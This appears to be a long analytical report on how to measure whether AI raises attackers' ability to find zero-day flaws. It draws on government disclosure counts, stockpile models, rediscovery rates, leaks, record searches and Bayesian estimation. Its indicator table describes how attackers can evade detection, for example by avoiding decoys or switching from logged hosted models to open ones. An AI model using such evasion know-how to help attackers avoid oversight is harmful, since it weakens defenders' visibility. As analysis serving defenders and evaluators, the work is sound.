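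The first actual count comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. It disclosed 29 when they were first submitted and the other 10 on reconsideration, having kept them in earlier years. The page doesn't give the number of flaws reviewed or kept, their severity, how long the government had held the ten, or why it decided to release them. Zero Day points out that if the government released the ten because others had started exploiting them, the public would have some evidence of how often outsiders find the government's flaws.

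The government's 39 disclosures in 2023 are hard to reconcile with the NSA's 91% disclosure rate in 2015. If the 29 new flaws that the board disclosed were 91% of those it reviewed for the first time that year, it reviewed about 32 and kept about three. Since it also released ten that it had kept earlier, its stock of reviewed flaws shrank by at least seven. For the stock to stay level, the board would have had to keep at least ten new flaws, and so would have disclosed at most 29 out of 39 new ones, or 74%, at first review. Perhaps 2023 was unusual, or the NSA's 91% included flaws it had first kept and disclosed later. The NSA's rate in 2015 may also have been higher than the whole government's in 2023.

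Estimating the size of a government's stockpile requires knowing both how many flaws it keeps each year and how long each one lasts. A government that keeps ten a year would hold ten at a time if each lasted one year, but about 70 if each lasted about seven, as in the private stockpile RAND studied.

Congress is entitled to more than the public under the statute, reproduced on congress.wiki, which requires a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted, how many of those they disclosed and how many, by category, they excluded from review. The public appendix has to contain only the number disclosed and the number of those known to have patches. ODNI left out the second number, explaining that the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This is odd, because under the charter an agency that discloses a flaw is expected to follow up with the vendor. The duty to publish goes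 back to 2018, but ODNI had released only the 2023 appendix when Zero Day reported on it.

A longer series would still be hard to interpret. If disclosures rose from 39 to 390, AI might have helped the agencies find ten times as many flaws, or a new administration might have decided to keep fewer secret. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that the disclosure rate was one of the few places where a president could "set the dial" between defence and offence. He said he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. The published count could then fall even if AI helped the agencies find far more flaws. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs the number of flaws submitted, which is in the classified report.

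### Britain's board and China's 48 hours

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in 2018. Technical experts assess each flaw, a board that can include other departments considers cases that need further review, and a committee led by the head of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, oversees both. The default is to disclose, and at least once a year GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret. The process exempts flaws that a partner country has already assessed and flaws in products that their makers no longer support. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, provides outside oversight. The published description contains no counts, so it is even less useful than the American appendix for estimating the size of a stockpile.

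China doesn't publish a procedure for deciding which flaws its agencies keep secret. Since September 2021 it has required companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publishing details before a fix is ready and sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rule has an obvious defensive use, since the ministry can warn Chinese users about a flaw and press the vendor for a patch.

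Atlantic Council researchers traced the reports in 2023 and found that the ministry shares them with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely reason. These findings are decent evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them in attacks. Chinese groups also get exploits from contractors and their own researchers, and Microsoft's comparison can't separate those exploits from ones based on the reports.

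A better test would compare the date a vendor reported each flaw with the date attacks on it began, which investigators can sometimes determine. If Chinese groups often started using flaws in the days after a report, and other countries' groups didn't, the Chinese groups would probably be using the reports. Vendors would have to share the filing dates, which they seldom make public.

The rule may also let attackers benefit from AI without using it themselves. Suppose a researcher's AI finds 100 flaws in a product sold in China and the vendor needs a month to fix them. The ministry could know about all 100 for four weeks before customers get a patch. If intelligence officers see them too, defenders' AI has given those officers 100 more flaws they can use for a short time, and no AI provider's logs would show misuse. Measuring this effect requires a comparison with a scenario in which defenders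 don't have AI either.

### Whether to keep a flaw

The main argument for keeping flaws secret is that some intelligence isn't available any other way. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) recounts that Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, saw a case for using some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". For example, an agency might use a flaw in a foreign spy's router to learn which American companies that spy has broken into. Disclosing the flaw would cut off that access and might reveal how the agency works.

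Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, argued that a government following the process in good faith might disclose very little. If rediscovery is as rare as RAND found, a patch usually fixes a flaw that nobody else was about to exploit. Rivals may also look for flaws in different places. Clary cites two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlap with American ones.

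Critics reply that a flaw in a common product endangers everyone who uses it, including the government's own citizens, and that a secret flaw can leak even if nobody rediscovers it. Clary accepts that RAND's figures don't cover theft. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Within three months, two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used the exploit to spread around the world. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites both as examples of the harm that can result. Peter Williams's sales to a Russian broker are a more recent case.

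Theft differs from rediscovery because it can expose a whole stockpile at once. If a stockpile holds 200 flaws and has a 2% chance each year of being stolen in full, the expected loss from theft is four flaws a year, compared with 27 from an ordinary loss rate of 13.7%. Most years would pass without a theft, but when one happened, other attackers would get all 200 flaws with working exploits, and vendors would have to write 200 patches in a hurry.

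AI weakens Clary's argument if it makes rediscovery more common. At a loss rate of 13.7% a year, about 36% of flaws are lost within three years, compared with 88% at a rate of 50%. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers no longer need to read about a flaw because "they can ask their own LLM". Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, was writing about reports to software maintainers, but his point also applies to agencies. A flaw that anyone's model can find won't stay secret for long, so an agency gains little by keeping it. Reporting it may not help much either, since the maintainers' own models could find it. The hard decisions are about flaws that only an agency's best people or models can find, and a low rediscovery rate is most plausible for those flaws.

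### A process built for dozens of flaws

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the United States should replace its process for deciding which software flaws to retain for offensive operations, because AI will soon find many more of them. Healey and Daniel note that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor. Daniel knew the process from the inside, having been Obama's cybersecurity adviser when it became public.

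A board that discloses 39 flaws a year can discuss each one. If AI led agencies to submit 5,000 a year, a board that met monthly would have to settle more than 400 at each meeting. It also has to review every flaw it has kept secret once a year. If it kept a tenth of each year's 5,000 and each lasted seven years, it would eventually have 3,500 of these reviews a year. It would probably have to decide most cases by a general rule or let software sort them.

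Such volumes would also make it unclear what counts as a flaw. An agency could run a model over thousands of programs and store 20,000 possible flaws without checking them. The charter applies to vulnerabilities the government has discovered, but doesn't settle whether an unchecked model report counts as one. If agencies submit only flaws their staff have confirmed, a large reserve of probable flaws could remain outside the process, and the annual count would depend on how many people were checking.

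The flood of new flaws has also strengthened some arguments for disclosure and weakened others. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects that widespread flaws may again drive incidents in the near term, as they did in 2003 when the SQL Slammer worm crippled internet traffic. That strengthens the case for fixing flaws in common software. But vendors and their customers are already struggling to keep up. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA that suggest rushed patching is breaking systems. Even if the government disclosed a hundred times as many flaws as it did in 2023, it would add only about 4% to the 100,000.

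The White House has so far responded to the flood with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes its launch in July as an attempt to centralise how organisations identify and fix flaws. According to *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, from the think tank AEI, the Treasury runs Gold Eagle, which builds on a coordination centre that Carnegie Mellon University has had since 1988. AEI regards protection from liability as the most important policy choice, because companies are reluctant to share what they know about flaws without it. In August, Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that other experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, although they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch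 first.

Gold Eagle could be useful for measurement even if the sceptics are right about patching. If it recorded who found each flaw, when and with which model, its staff could calculate how often independent finders reach the same flaw. An official with clearance could also compare its list with the flaws that agencies are keeping. If agencies held 300 flaws and 45 of them turned up in Gold Eagle within a year, the collision rate would be 15%, measured on a real stockpile and with today's tools. Companies would have to trust that Gold Eagle was not passing new flaws to the NSA for use in attacks, which would create the same problem as China's reporting rule.

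### Leaks as accidental audits

A leak reveals part of a stockpile that its owner wanted to hide. Herr and colleagues used the Shadow Brokers' files to estimate how often others find the same vulnerabilities. Of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, one had already been used in somebody else's attacks and patched. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20%, which they advised readers to treat sceptically.

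Five cases are far too few to estimate the rediscovery rate. The chance of finding exactly one match among five flaws would be about 20% if the true rate were 5%, and about 16% if it were 50%. The result therefore hardly helps distinguish between rediscovery being rare and it happening to half of all flaws. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

Even that interval is valid only if the five were a random sample of the NSA's flaws, and outsiders don't know how the Shadow Brokers got them or what the group held back. If a stockpile has 100 flaws and others have found ten of them, a leaker can make the rate look like anything from zero to 100% by choosing which five to publish. The 20% also has no time period. It would be a yearly rate if the NSA had held the five for one year, but the yearly rate would be about 5% if it had held them for four.

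WikiLeaks' publication of CIA material in March 2017 revived the argument about hoarding flaws, but Clary saw nothing in it to suggest that the government kept too many. The evidence was similarly limited, because it showed some of the agency's tools but not how many flaws the agency had disclosed or how many others it still had.

A leaked inventory with dates would be much more valuable than leaked tools, but it could mislead an evaluator looking for AI's effect. Suppose an agency has added 20 flaws every year and lost 13.7% of its stock each year. Its inventory would contain nearly all of the 20 flaws from the latest year but only about seven of the 20 from seven years earlier. Anyone who counted the entries by date would conclude that the agency had almost tripled the number of flaws it added each year, just as AI tools were spreading. An evaluator could correct for this by dividing each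 year's entries by the share expected to survive, which again requires a loss rate. A record of every flaw the agency had ever acquired, including those it had since lost, would avoid the problem.

### Statistics that wouldn't expose a flaw

Agencies could release much better evidence than leaks provide without naming a product or giving the size of their stockpile, because ratios are enough for many purposes. Suppose an agency announced that its yearly additions had tripled since 2023 and that its loss rate had risen from 14% to 25%. An evaluator could calculate that its steady stock had grown by a factor of 3 ÷ (25 ÷ 14), or about 1.7, whether the agency held 50 flaws or 5,000.

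| Confidential figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Change in flaws found per researcher | Growth in the agency's ability to find flaws |
| Change in working days per exploit | Whether more finds mean more usable exploits |
| Share of the stock lost each year, by cause | How fast other finders are catching up |
| Share kept after review, by severity | Whether policy explains a change in disclosures |
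| Share of kept flaws that a new model can find | How much of the stock a defender or rival could find |

None of these changes measures uplift by itself, because agencies also hire people and buy other tools. An agency could measure uplift by running a trial on its own staff. It could choose 40 programs of similar size and difficulty, randomly assign 20 to teams with AI and 20 to teams with the best other tools, and give each team a month. If the AI teams found 60 exploitable flaws and the others found 20, AI would have tripled the number found under those conditions. RAND's trial couldn't show this because it studied novices and people with some technical background, not the kind of experts an agency employs to carry out hidden attacks. The agency would need to publish only the ratio and its margin of error.

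The NSA could also produce the last figure in the table. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models and wants access to "all" of them. It also keeps the records of the equities process, so it could run each new model on software that it knows has a secret flaw and count how often the model finds the flaw. If a model found 60 of 200 flaws, the agency could report a rate of 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points for similar flaws it might acquire later. It would have to run the model on its own machines, since sending the software to a provider could reveal which products it was interested in.

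Agencies will object that rivals could learn something even from a ratio. If a foreign service learned that the NSA's loss rate had doubled, it might search American targets' software harder, or use the flaws it already knows about sooner. Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing a year late, rounding to broad ranges and leaving out any group with fewer than, say, 20 flaws. They could give exact figures to the congressional committees, which already receive classified counts, and let an inspector confirm that the public ranges match those figures. Wyden's office told Zero Day that the reports the committees now receive don't allow proper oversight, so the change would help the committees too.

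The inspector would also have to check the definitions. An agency that wanted to look restrained could count an exploit chain as one flaw if it kept the chain and as three if it disclosed it. It could also move purchases into the exempt categories, so that the share kept after review fell while the stockpile grew. The statistics would have to include exempt flaws, at least as a total. They would still cover only the agencies that agreed to publish, not ransomware gangs or Chinese contractors.

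## Which indicators survive deliberate concealment

Attackers can interfere with some indicators much more easily than others. An agency that publishes figures about its stockpile can stop publishing them. A spy can keep a flaw off the known-exploited lists by using it rarely, but can't stop someone in another country from finding the same flaw and reporting it.

### Five questions for each indicator

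An evaluator can compare the indicators by asking who controls each one, how hard it would be for attackers to hide from it, and whether hiding makes the result too high or too low. The delay before the evidence arrives also matters, as does whether AI changes the link between the indicator and what attackers are doing. Analysts learn to interpret an indicator from past data, and what they learned may no longer hold once both attackers and defenders use AI.

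| Indicator | Who controls it | What hiding costs attackers | Effect of hiding | Delay | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | Evaluators, AI companies | Attackers play no part | None, though private models are missing | Weeks | Models outgrow the tests |
| Exploited-flaw lists, zero-day counts | Attackers, then victims and vendors | Fewer victims per flaw | Too low | Months to years | Both hiding and detection may improve |
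| Time from publication to attack | Attackers, then victims and vendors | Fewer victims per flaw | Attackers look slower | Months to years | Defenders publish more and may expose old attacks sooner |
| AI providers' logs | AI companies | Using a weaker or self-run model | Too low | Days for the company, longer for the public | Open models make leaving cheaper |
| Traces of AI in attacks | Attackers, then investigators | A little care | Usually too low | Weeks to years | Ordinary code looks AI-written too |
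| Decoys | Defenders | Giving up attacks on random machines | Too low | Hours to days | New models need new tests |
| Rediscovery rates | Independent finders, vendors | Avoiding flaws that others look for | Stockpiles look too short-lived | Months to years | Shared models find the same flaws |
| Exploit prices | Buyers and sellers | Building in-house or dealing privately | Either way | Months to years | Easy exploits leave the market |
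| Government disclosure counts | The agencies themselves | Almost nothing | Either way | Over a year | Too many flaws for case-by-case review |
| Leaks | Leakers | Better internal security | Unknown | Years | Leaked stockpiles go out of date faster |
| New models on old code | Evaluators | Giving up flaws that models can find | Hidden attacks are missing from the sample | Until someone exposes the attack | Models may remember the answers |
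| Searches of stored records | Whoever kept the records | Avoiding machines that keep records | Too low | Until disclosure | Searching gets cheaper |

How much attackers lose by avoiding decoy systems, or honeypots, depends on who they are. A criminal who scans the whole internet for victims can avoid honeypots only by giving up the scanning, and most of the income with it. A spy who wants files from three particular embassies would not touch a honeypot anyway, and so gives up nothing. *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras's 2012 study of zero-day attacks, notes that such attacks are rare and unlikely to show up in honeypots, and gives this as a reason not to rely on them.

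The time from publication to attack is harder to judge, because concealment can raise the measured average and later discovery can lower it. While an early attack stays secret, the first known attack is a later one, and attackers look slower than they are. If investigators then expose the early attack, the average can drop sharply. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a mean of minus seven days from the security firm Mandiant and takes it to mean that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists. But the mean would also be minus seven if attackers exploited nine flaws 20 days after the patch and one flaw 250 days before it. Discovering one old intrusion like Cisco's can therefore make attackers as a group look faster even if their speed hasn't changed.

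Zero-day counts are also incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its figures may change as past incidents come to light. It also notes that every zero-day in its 2025 data has a patch, so the count leaves out flaws that were known to be exploited but not yet patched.

Rediscovery, where others find the same flaws attackers are using, survives concealment better than most indicators. Attackers can make it less likely by choosing obscure products or flaws that models tend to miss, but AI helps least with those flaws, so the attackers give up part of the uplift. Evaluators still have to correct for attackers and defenders searching in different places.

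### When to use a stockpiled exploit

Attackers also choose when to attack, which affects whether a stockpile of exploits shows up in the record. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker's choice of whether to use a single exploit this year or keep it. Waiting may bring a better occasion, but the flaw may disappear in the meantime.

The model has two main quantities. *Stealth* is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if its holder uses it now. *Persistence* is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder keeps it, so it is one minus the yearly loss rate of an unused exploit. The holder knows how much is at stake this year, but for future years knows only how likely each level is. The best plan is to pick a threshold and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. The exploit's value under that plan is:

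*value = u × g ÷ [(1 − wP) + u × w × (P − S)]*

Here *u* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *g* is the average gain when they do, *P* is persistence and *S* is stealth. The factor *w* is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain today. The numerator is the average yearly gain while the exploit works. The denominator combines the value lost by waiting with the extra risk from using the exploit.

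Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, which is one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples. As in their calculations, *w* is 0.9 and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. With persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 16, the holder acts in a third of years and gains 24 on average in those years. The exploit's value is 8 ÷ (0.19 + 0.135), or 24.6.

| Use the exploit when stakes reach | Share of years | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.5 |
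|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/6 | 20.7 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1/3 | **24.6** | 12.8 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 21.7 | **14.3** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| 1 | every year | 17.6 | 13.5 |

When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the best threshold drops from 16 to 4 and the holder acts twice as often. The values near the bottom of the last column are so close that a holder could reasonably act anywhere from every other year to every year. The model therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

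High stealth also favours early use, because an exploit that survives use can be used again. A holder has most reason to wait when using the exploit would probably destroy it, it would probably still work later if left unused, and a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Criminals who steal credit card numbers gain about the same every year, so in the model they should use an exploit immediately and keep using it until it stops working.

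Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real events, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days. If each had a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would have been 66%, which is a reason to use the worm soon. The stakes were also high, and the designers worked hard on stealth.

The cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev explain routine Chinese espionage by suggesting that the exploits had a short life or that the victims were slow to notice, but they had no separate measurement of either. They treat China's 2010 halt of rare earth exports to Japan as a similar choice. Its timing didn't fit the model, and they concluded that China had acted too early. It is hard to see what would count against the model if a mismatch is treated as the attacker's mistake.

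Their benchmark for persistence also looks too high. They set it close to 1 for browser flaws because a study had found that only about 3 to 5% were rediscovered over three years. *Taking Stock* later found rediscovery rates at least twice as high, and the RAND stockpile probably lost 10 to 20% a year.

### A burst without new ability

Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing exploit market to make people who hold exploits use them sooner, because more people searching for vulnerabilities makes it more likely that someone else will find the same ones. AI-aided patching should have the same effect, so attacks can rise even if attackers have gained no new ability.

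Take a holder with 60 exploits who adds 15 a year, with each exploit meant for a separate target that has its own stakes. At persistence 0.9 the holder uses a third of them, or 20, each year. A quarter of the stock stops working each year, so the stock stays at 60. Then defenders' AI cuts persistence to 0.5, and the holder switches to the lower threshold:

| Year | Exploits available | Exploits used |
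|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 20 |
| First year after | 60 | 40 |
| Second year | 35 | 23 |
| Third year | 27 | 18 |
| Eventually | 22.5 | 15 |

This attacker finds no more flaws than before, and each exploit is worth about 40% less, but an evaluator who saw only the first year might conclude that AI had doubled what the attacker could do. Later the number of attacks falls below its old level, although the attacker is still just as good at finding flaws.

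*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, asked whether holders of stockpiled exploits were about to use them. The post's author, who has no substantial background in security, also gave reasons for doubt, including that Mythos may not find the kinds of flaws that make the most valuable exploits. If it doesn't, those exploits will stay usable for nearly as long as before. But holders act on how long they expect their exploits to last, so fear alone could cause a burst of use.

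The best occasions may also be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting is still the better choice. In the model, this holds if the gap is large enough. If each level of stakes were worth 20 times the one below, instead of twice, the holder should wait for the top level at either persistence value, and there would be no burst.

The post also suggests that holders who expect to get powerful AI will value their current exploits less and feel less urgency to use them. But that expectation could instead make them more willing to use an exploit when less is at stake, because losing it matters less if it is easy to replace. Axelrod and Iliev's formula can't settle this because it values a single exploit and leaves out the difficulty of replacing it.

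AI may also reduce stealth. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, though he knew only roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough, an attack that leaves a few clues could lead others to the flaw. Using an exploit then becomes riskier, which is a reason to save it for something important. In the example, if persistence falls to 0.5 but stealth falls to 0.05 instead of 0.25, the best threshold is 8 and the holder acts in half of all years. That is still more often than before, but the burst is smaller.

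Google's count of zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month in 2026, and some of that rise could come from people using zero-days they had already stockpiled. The age of the vulnerable code would help test this explanation. A flaw in code that a vendor first shipped in August 2026 can't have come from a stockpile built in 2025, so a rise in attacks on new code would suggest that the flaws were newly discovered. A rise confined to old code would be ambiguous, because AI also finds flaws that have existed for decades.

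The evaluator would have to leave out attacks that began after the patch. As Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain, a patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so attacks that follow one may come from people who never had a stockpile.

A period with few observed attacks can also come before a burst of them. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake, because an attacker may be saving exploits for when the stakes are higher. If someone holding exploits waits for an event with a one-in-six chance of happening each year, there is a 40% chance of five quiet years in a row. A war would raise the stakes for many targets at once, so the holder might use dozens of exploits within weeks. Even if AI had tripled the number of exploits the holder found during the quiet years, the attack record would have looked the same until the war.

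### How long today's sources will last

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* assesses six sources of information by how much they reveal and how likely they are to persist. Its outlook is fairly optimistic for controlled tests and defenders' own use of AI, which show what models can do. The outlook is more pessimistic for investigations of attacks and AI providers' logs, which show what attackers do with the models, although the paper describes the logs as the clearest source available today.

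The remaining two sources are public hacking tools and underground forums. The tools show the minimum that any attacker could use, but their makers may stop releasing them. On the forums, people exaggerate and sell poor products, and skilled attackers rarely discuss their work. A study of forum conversations from the first half of 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical about AI, a finding that the essay itself describes as probably out of date.

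The essay predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Later evidence mostly supports this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes Forescout's tests of 50 models, including open-source and underground ones. In 2026, all the models tested could do basic vulnerability research, and half could produce working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at the research and 93% had failed to develop exploits.

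A researcher writing for the internet registry APNIC (2026) used older commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to replicate findings from frontier models. In his structured workflow, one agent kept a journal and decided which specialist agent should work next. The workflow also found new zero-days in widely used software. An attacker with a good workflow may therefore not need a model whose provider keeps logs. But hosted models are still convenient, and even the framework that Google described in November used leading ones for part of its work. Providers will probably keep catching some attackers through logs, while the share they catch becomes harder to estimate.

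The essay may be too pessimistic about investigations, at least in the short run. The AI-written exploit from May and the framework from November both came to light this year and revealed more about AI's role than any count of attacks could. But both discoveries depended on evidence that the attackers failed to protect. The Next Web interpreted the May case to mean that criminals were using AI to find such flaws "at scale", but one recovered script isn't enough evidence for that claim.

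Evidence from investigations also depends on how often victims report attacks, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If a new law raised that to 60%, the police would hear of four times as many attacks even if criminals changed nothing. Such a law would make the record more complete, but it would also make it harder to tell whether attacks had increased.

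Controlled tests partly deserve their high ranking because attackers can't interfere with them, but they become less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved AISI's newest range in every run, so that range can't be used to measure how much better the next model is. The essay recommends testing AI attackers against AI defenders, which would keep the difficulty rising, and measuring how well models avoid detection.

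The essay is right that evidence about capability will last longer than evidence about use. It doesn't consider rediscovery, prices or the statistics governments could publish, and it says little about re-examining old evidence.

### Running new models on old code

Testing new models on old code that contains zero-days attackers were caught using would help estimate how much of a stockpile defenders could expose. Running the same test with models available at the time of each attack can also help show whether AI found those flaws for the attackers. If those models can't find a flaw after many attempts, AI probably didn't find it for the attacker, unless the attacker had a better private model or a skilled person guiding it. If they can find it, AI may have done so. For example, if the models find 16 of 40 such flaws, AI could have found about 40% of similar flaws, give or take 15 percentage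 points, although people may have found all of them.

A comparison over time would reveal more. If the same model found 20% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2021 and 45% of those they used in 2026, that would suggest attackers had moved towards the kinds of flaw that AI finds. Attackers could avoid producing this pattern only by not using such flaws.

Models that had memorised the older flaws would inflate the 2021 figure. A rise by 2026 would still be convincing, but a flat result would mean little. Defenders' AI also now finds flaws that turn out to be under attack already. Those would raise the 2026 figure whether or not attackers had used AI, so the evaluator should count only flaws that were discovered because somebody noticed an attack.

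The nearest published attempt is Anthropic's work with Mozilla. Before looking for new flaws in Firefox, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search older versions of the code for flaws that already had CVEs. The model found a high percentage of them, but Anthropic didn't know how far to trust the result because some of the flaws could have been in the training data. The test also included past flaws whether or not attackers had exploited them, so it doesn't show what attackers could have found with AI.

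Anthropic then switched to the current version of Firefox, where the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. When evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic again relied mainly on unknown flaws, largely for the same reason. *ZeroDayBench* also uses new flaws, giving models 22 critical ones to find and patch. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 couldn't reliably find and patch them on their own, but much stronger models have come out since.

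Testing a model on newly discovered flaws avoids the problem of memorization, but nobody knows whether attackers held those flaws. Testing it only on flaws used in attacks that were exposed after its training data ends would avoid both problems. This would leave perhaps a few months' worth of cases for each model, and fewer with readable source code, so several evaluators would probably have to pool their results over a year or two. Such a test still appears to be only a proposal.

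### Searching old records again

Once a flaw is public, researchers can search stored records for attacks on it that nobody recognised at the time, and some have done so. The attacker can't change copies of those records that someone else has kept.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched 11 million computers for zero-day attacks. They started with disclosed flaws in Windows software and used the security company Symantec's public threat descriptions to identify malware that exploited them. Antivirus reports gave them the exact files involved. They then searched a history of 300 million files for the first appearance of each one. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

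The search found 18 flaws, 11 of which had not previbeen known as zero-days. Fifteen had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so the method could detect fairly narrow attacks. But Symantec's analysts had identified 43 zero-days over the same years, and the search found at most seven of them, or about one in six.

If the method caught the same share of unknown cases as of known ones, there were about 68 unknown cases, rather than just the 11 it found. The real number could be lower, because some of the 43 known cases may have been in products outside the search. It could also be higher if the attackers nobody had noticed left fewer files behind. The method missed some attacks through websites, some malware that changed its form, and some narrowly targeted attacks.

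For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel collected network traffic for two years. They ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, replacing each after roughly ten minutes so that the addresses kept changing. The servers accepted connections and recorded whatever the visitor sent first. The researchers then searched all the traffic, which came from five million addresses, using attack signatures from Cisco, many of which were published after the traffic was recorded.

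The servers recorded attacks on 63 newly published flaws, about 10% of which had been attacked before publication, often long before. In half of the cases compared with CISA's list, the servers had recorded an attack more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw. The researchers also checked early matches by hand, because some signatures matched harmless traffic or ordinary password guessing, which would otherwise have been counted as zero-day attacks.

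Neither set of records would reliably reveal a careful spy. If a security company's software ran on 1% of the world's computers and an attacker infected 20 at random, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them kept a record. The cloud servers could record only attacks that reached random addresses on Amazon's network. Both methods therefore give a minimum, but a better one than the original record. Repeating them the same way each year would show whether the minimum is rising.

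Investigators already search old records for particular flaws, as Talos did after the discovery of the Cisco attacks. Searching after every important patch and publishing the results, including the searches that found nothing, still seems to be only a proposal. One obstacle is that many attack signatures are deliberately general and have no CVE attached. Jericho describes more than 15 years of such data that took extensive analysis to match to particular flaws. AI could do much of that matching, although people would need to check a sample of its results.

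The same search could start from flaws that defenders find with AI. Suppose analysts wrote signatures for 1,000 of them and found earlier attacks on five. Attackers would then have already been using about 0.5% of the flaws. This would measure defenders' overlap with real attackers, whereas most studies of rediscovery compare defenders with each other. If the search found no earlier attacks, the true rate would probably be below 0.3% for attacks that the records could have captured. The search would still miss flaws that attackers had found but never used, since these leave no trace in the records.

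## Combining the evidence into an estimate

None of these sources can settle the size of AI's uplift, but an evaluator can combine them by estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be if AI had helped attackers a lot, and how likely if it hadn't helped at all. The example in this section does this for an extortion gang that uses its exploits immediately and an intelligence agency that stockpiles them. The example's inputs are all invented.

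### The question and the starting odds

The question is whether AI tripled the number of exploitable flaws each attacker found in a year. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that this number either tripled or stayed the same, and that it would have stayed the same without AI.

The evaluator then sets a starting probability using controlled tests and all other evidence except the record of attacks. The tests make a tripling plausible, since several of Anthropic's Glasswing partners found bugs ten times as fast with AI. But those partners were searching their own code, and Aguirre and colleagues studied people less skilled than expert attackers, so neither result applies directly to a gang or an agency.

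Expert surveys can also inform the estimate. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked specialists about data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. When they assumed that AI able to help attackers build such worms was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. If there were only a 50% chance of the capability being widely available, the chance of such an attack would double instead of tripling.

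Because the evidence is so indirect, even odds are a reasonable starting point. The evaluator should write them down before looking at the attack record, along with a definition of a surge, such as a 50% rise in recorded exploitation. In 2026, Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about 70% and VulnCheck's half-yearly count rose by 10%, so someone who chose the source and threshold afterwards could conclude either that attacks had surged or that they hadn't.

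### The weight of a quiet year

Suppose recorded attacks don't surge during the year. If the gang's finds had tripled, the chance of seeing no surge would be only 0.1, because its extra attacks would have been hard to miss. If nothing had changed, the chance would be 0.9 rather than 1, because recorded attacks sometimes jump for other reasons.

If finds tripled in 100 of 200 such years, the record would be quiet in 10 of those 100 years and in 90 of the other 100. Finds would therefore have tripled in 10 of the 100 quiet years, so a quiet record lowers the chance of tripling from 50% to 10%.

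For the agency, suppose the chance of a quiet record is 0.6 if finds tripled and again 0.9 if they didn't. Now 60 of the 150 quiet years are ones in which finds tripled, so the chance falls only to 40%. The same silence is strong evidence about the gang and weak evidence about the agency. In general:

*chance after a quiet year = p × T ÷ [p × T + (1 − p) × N]*

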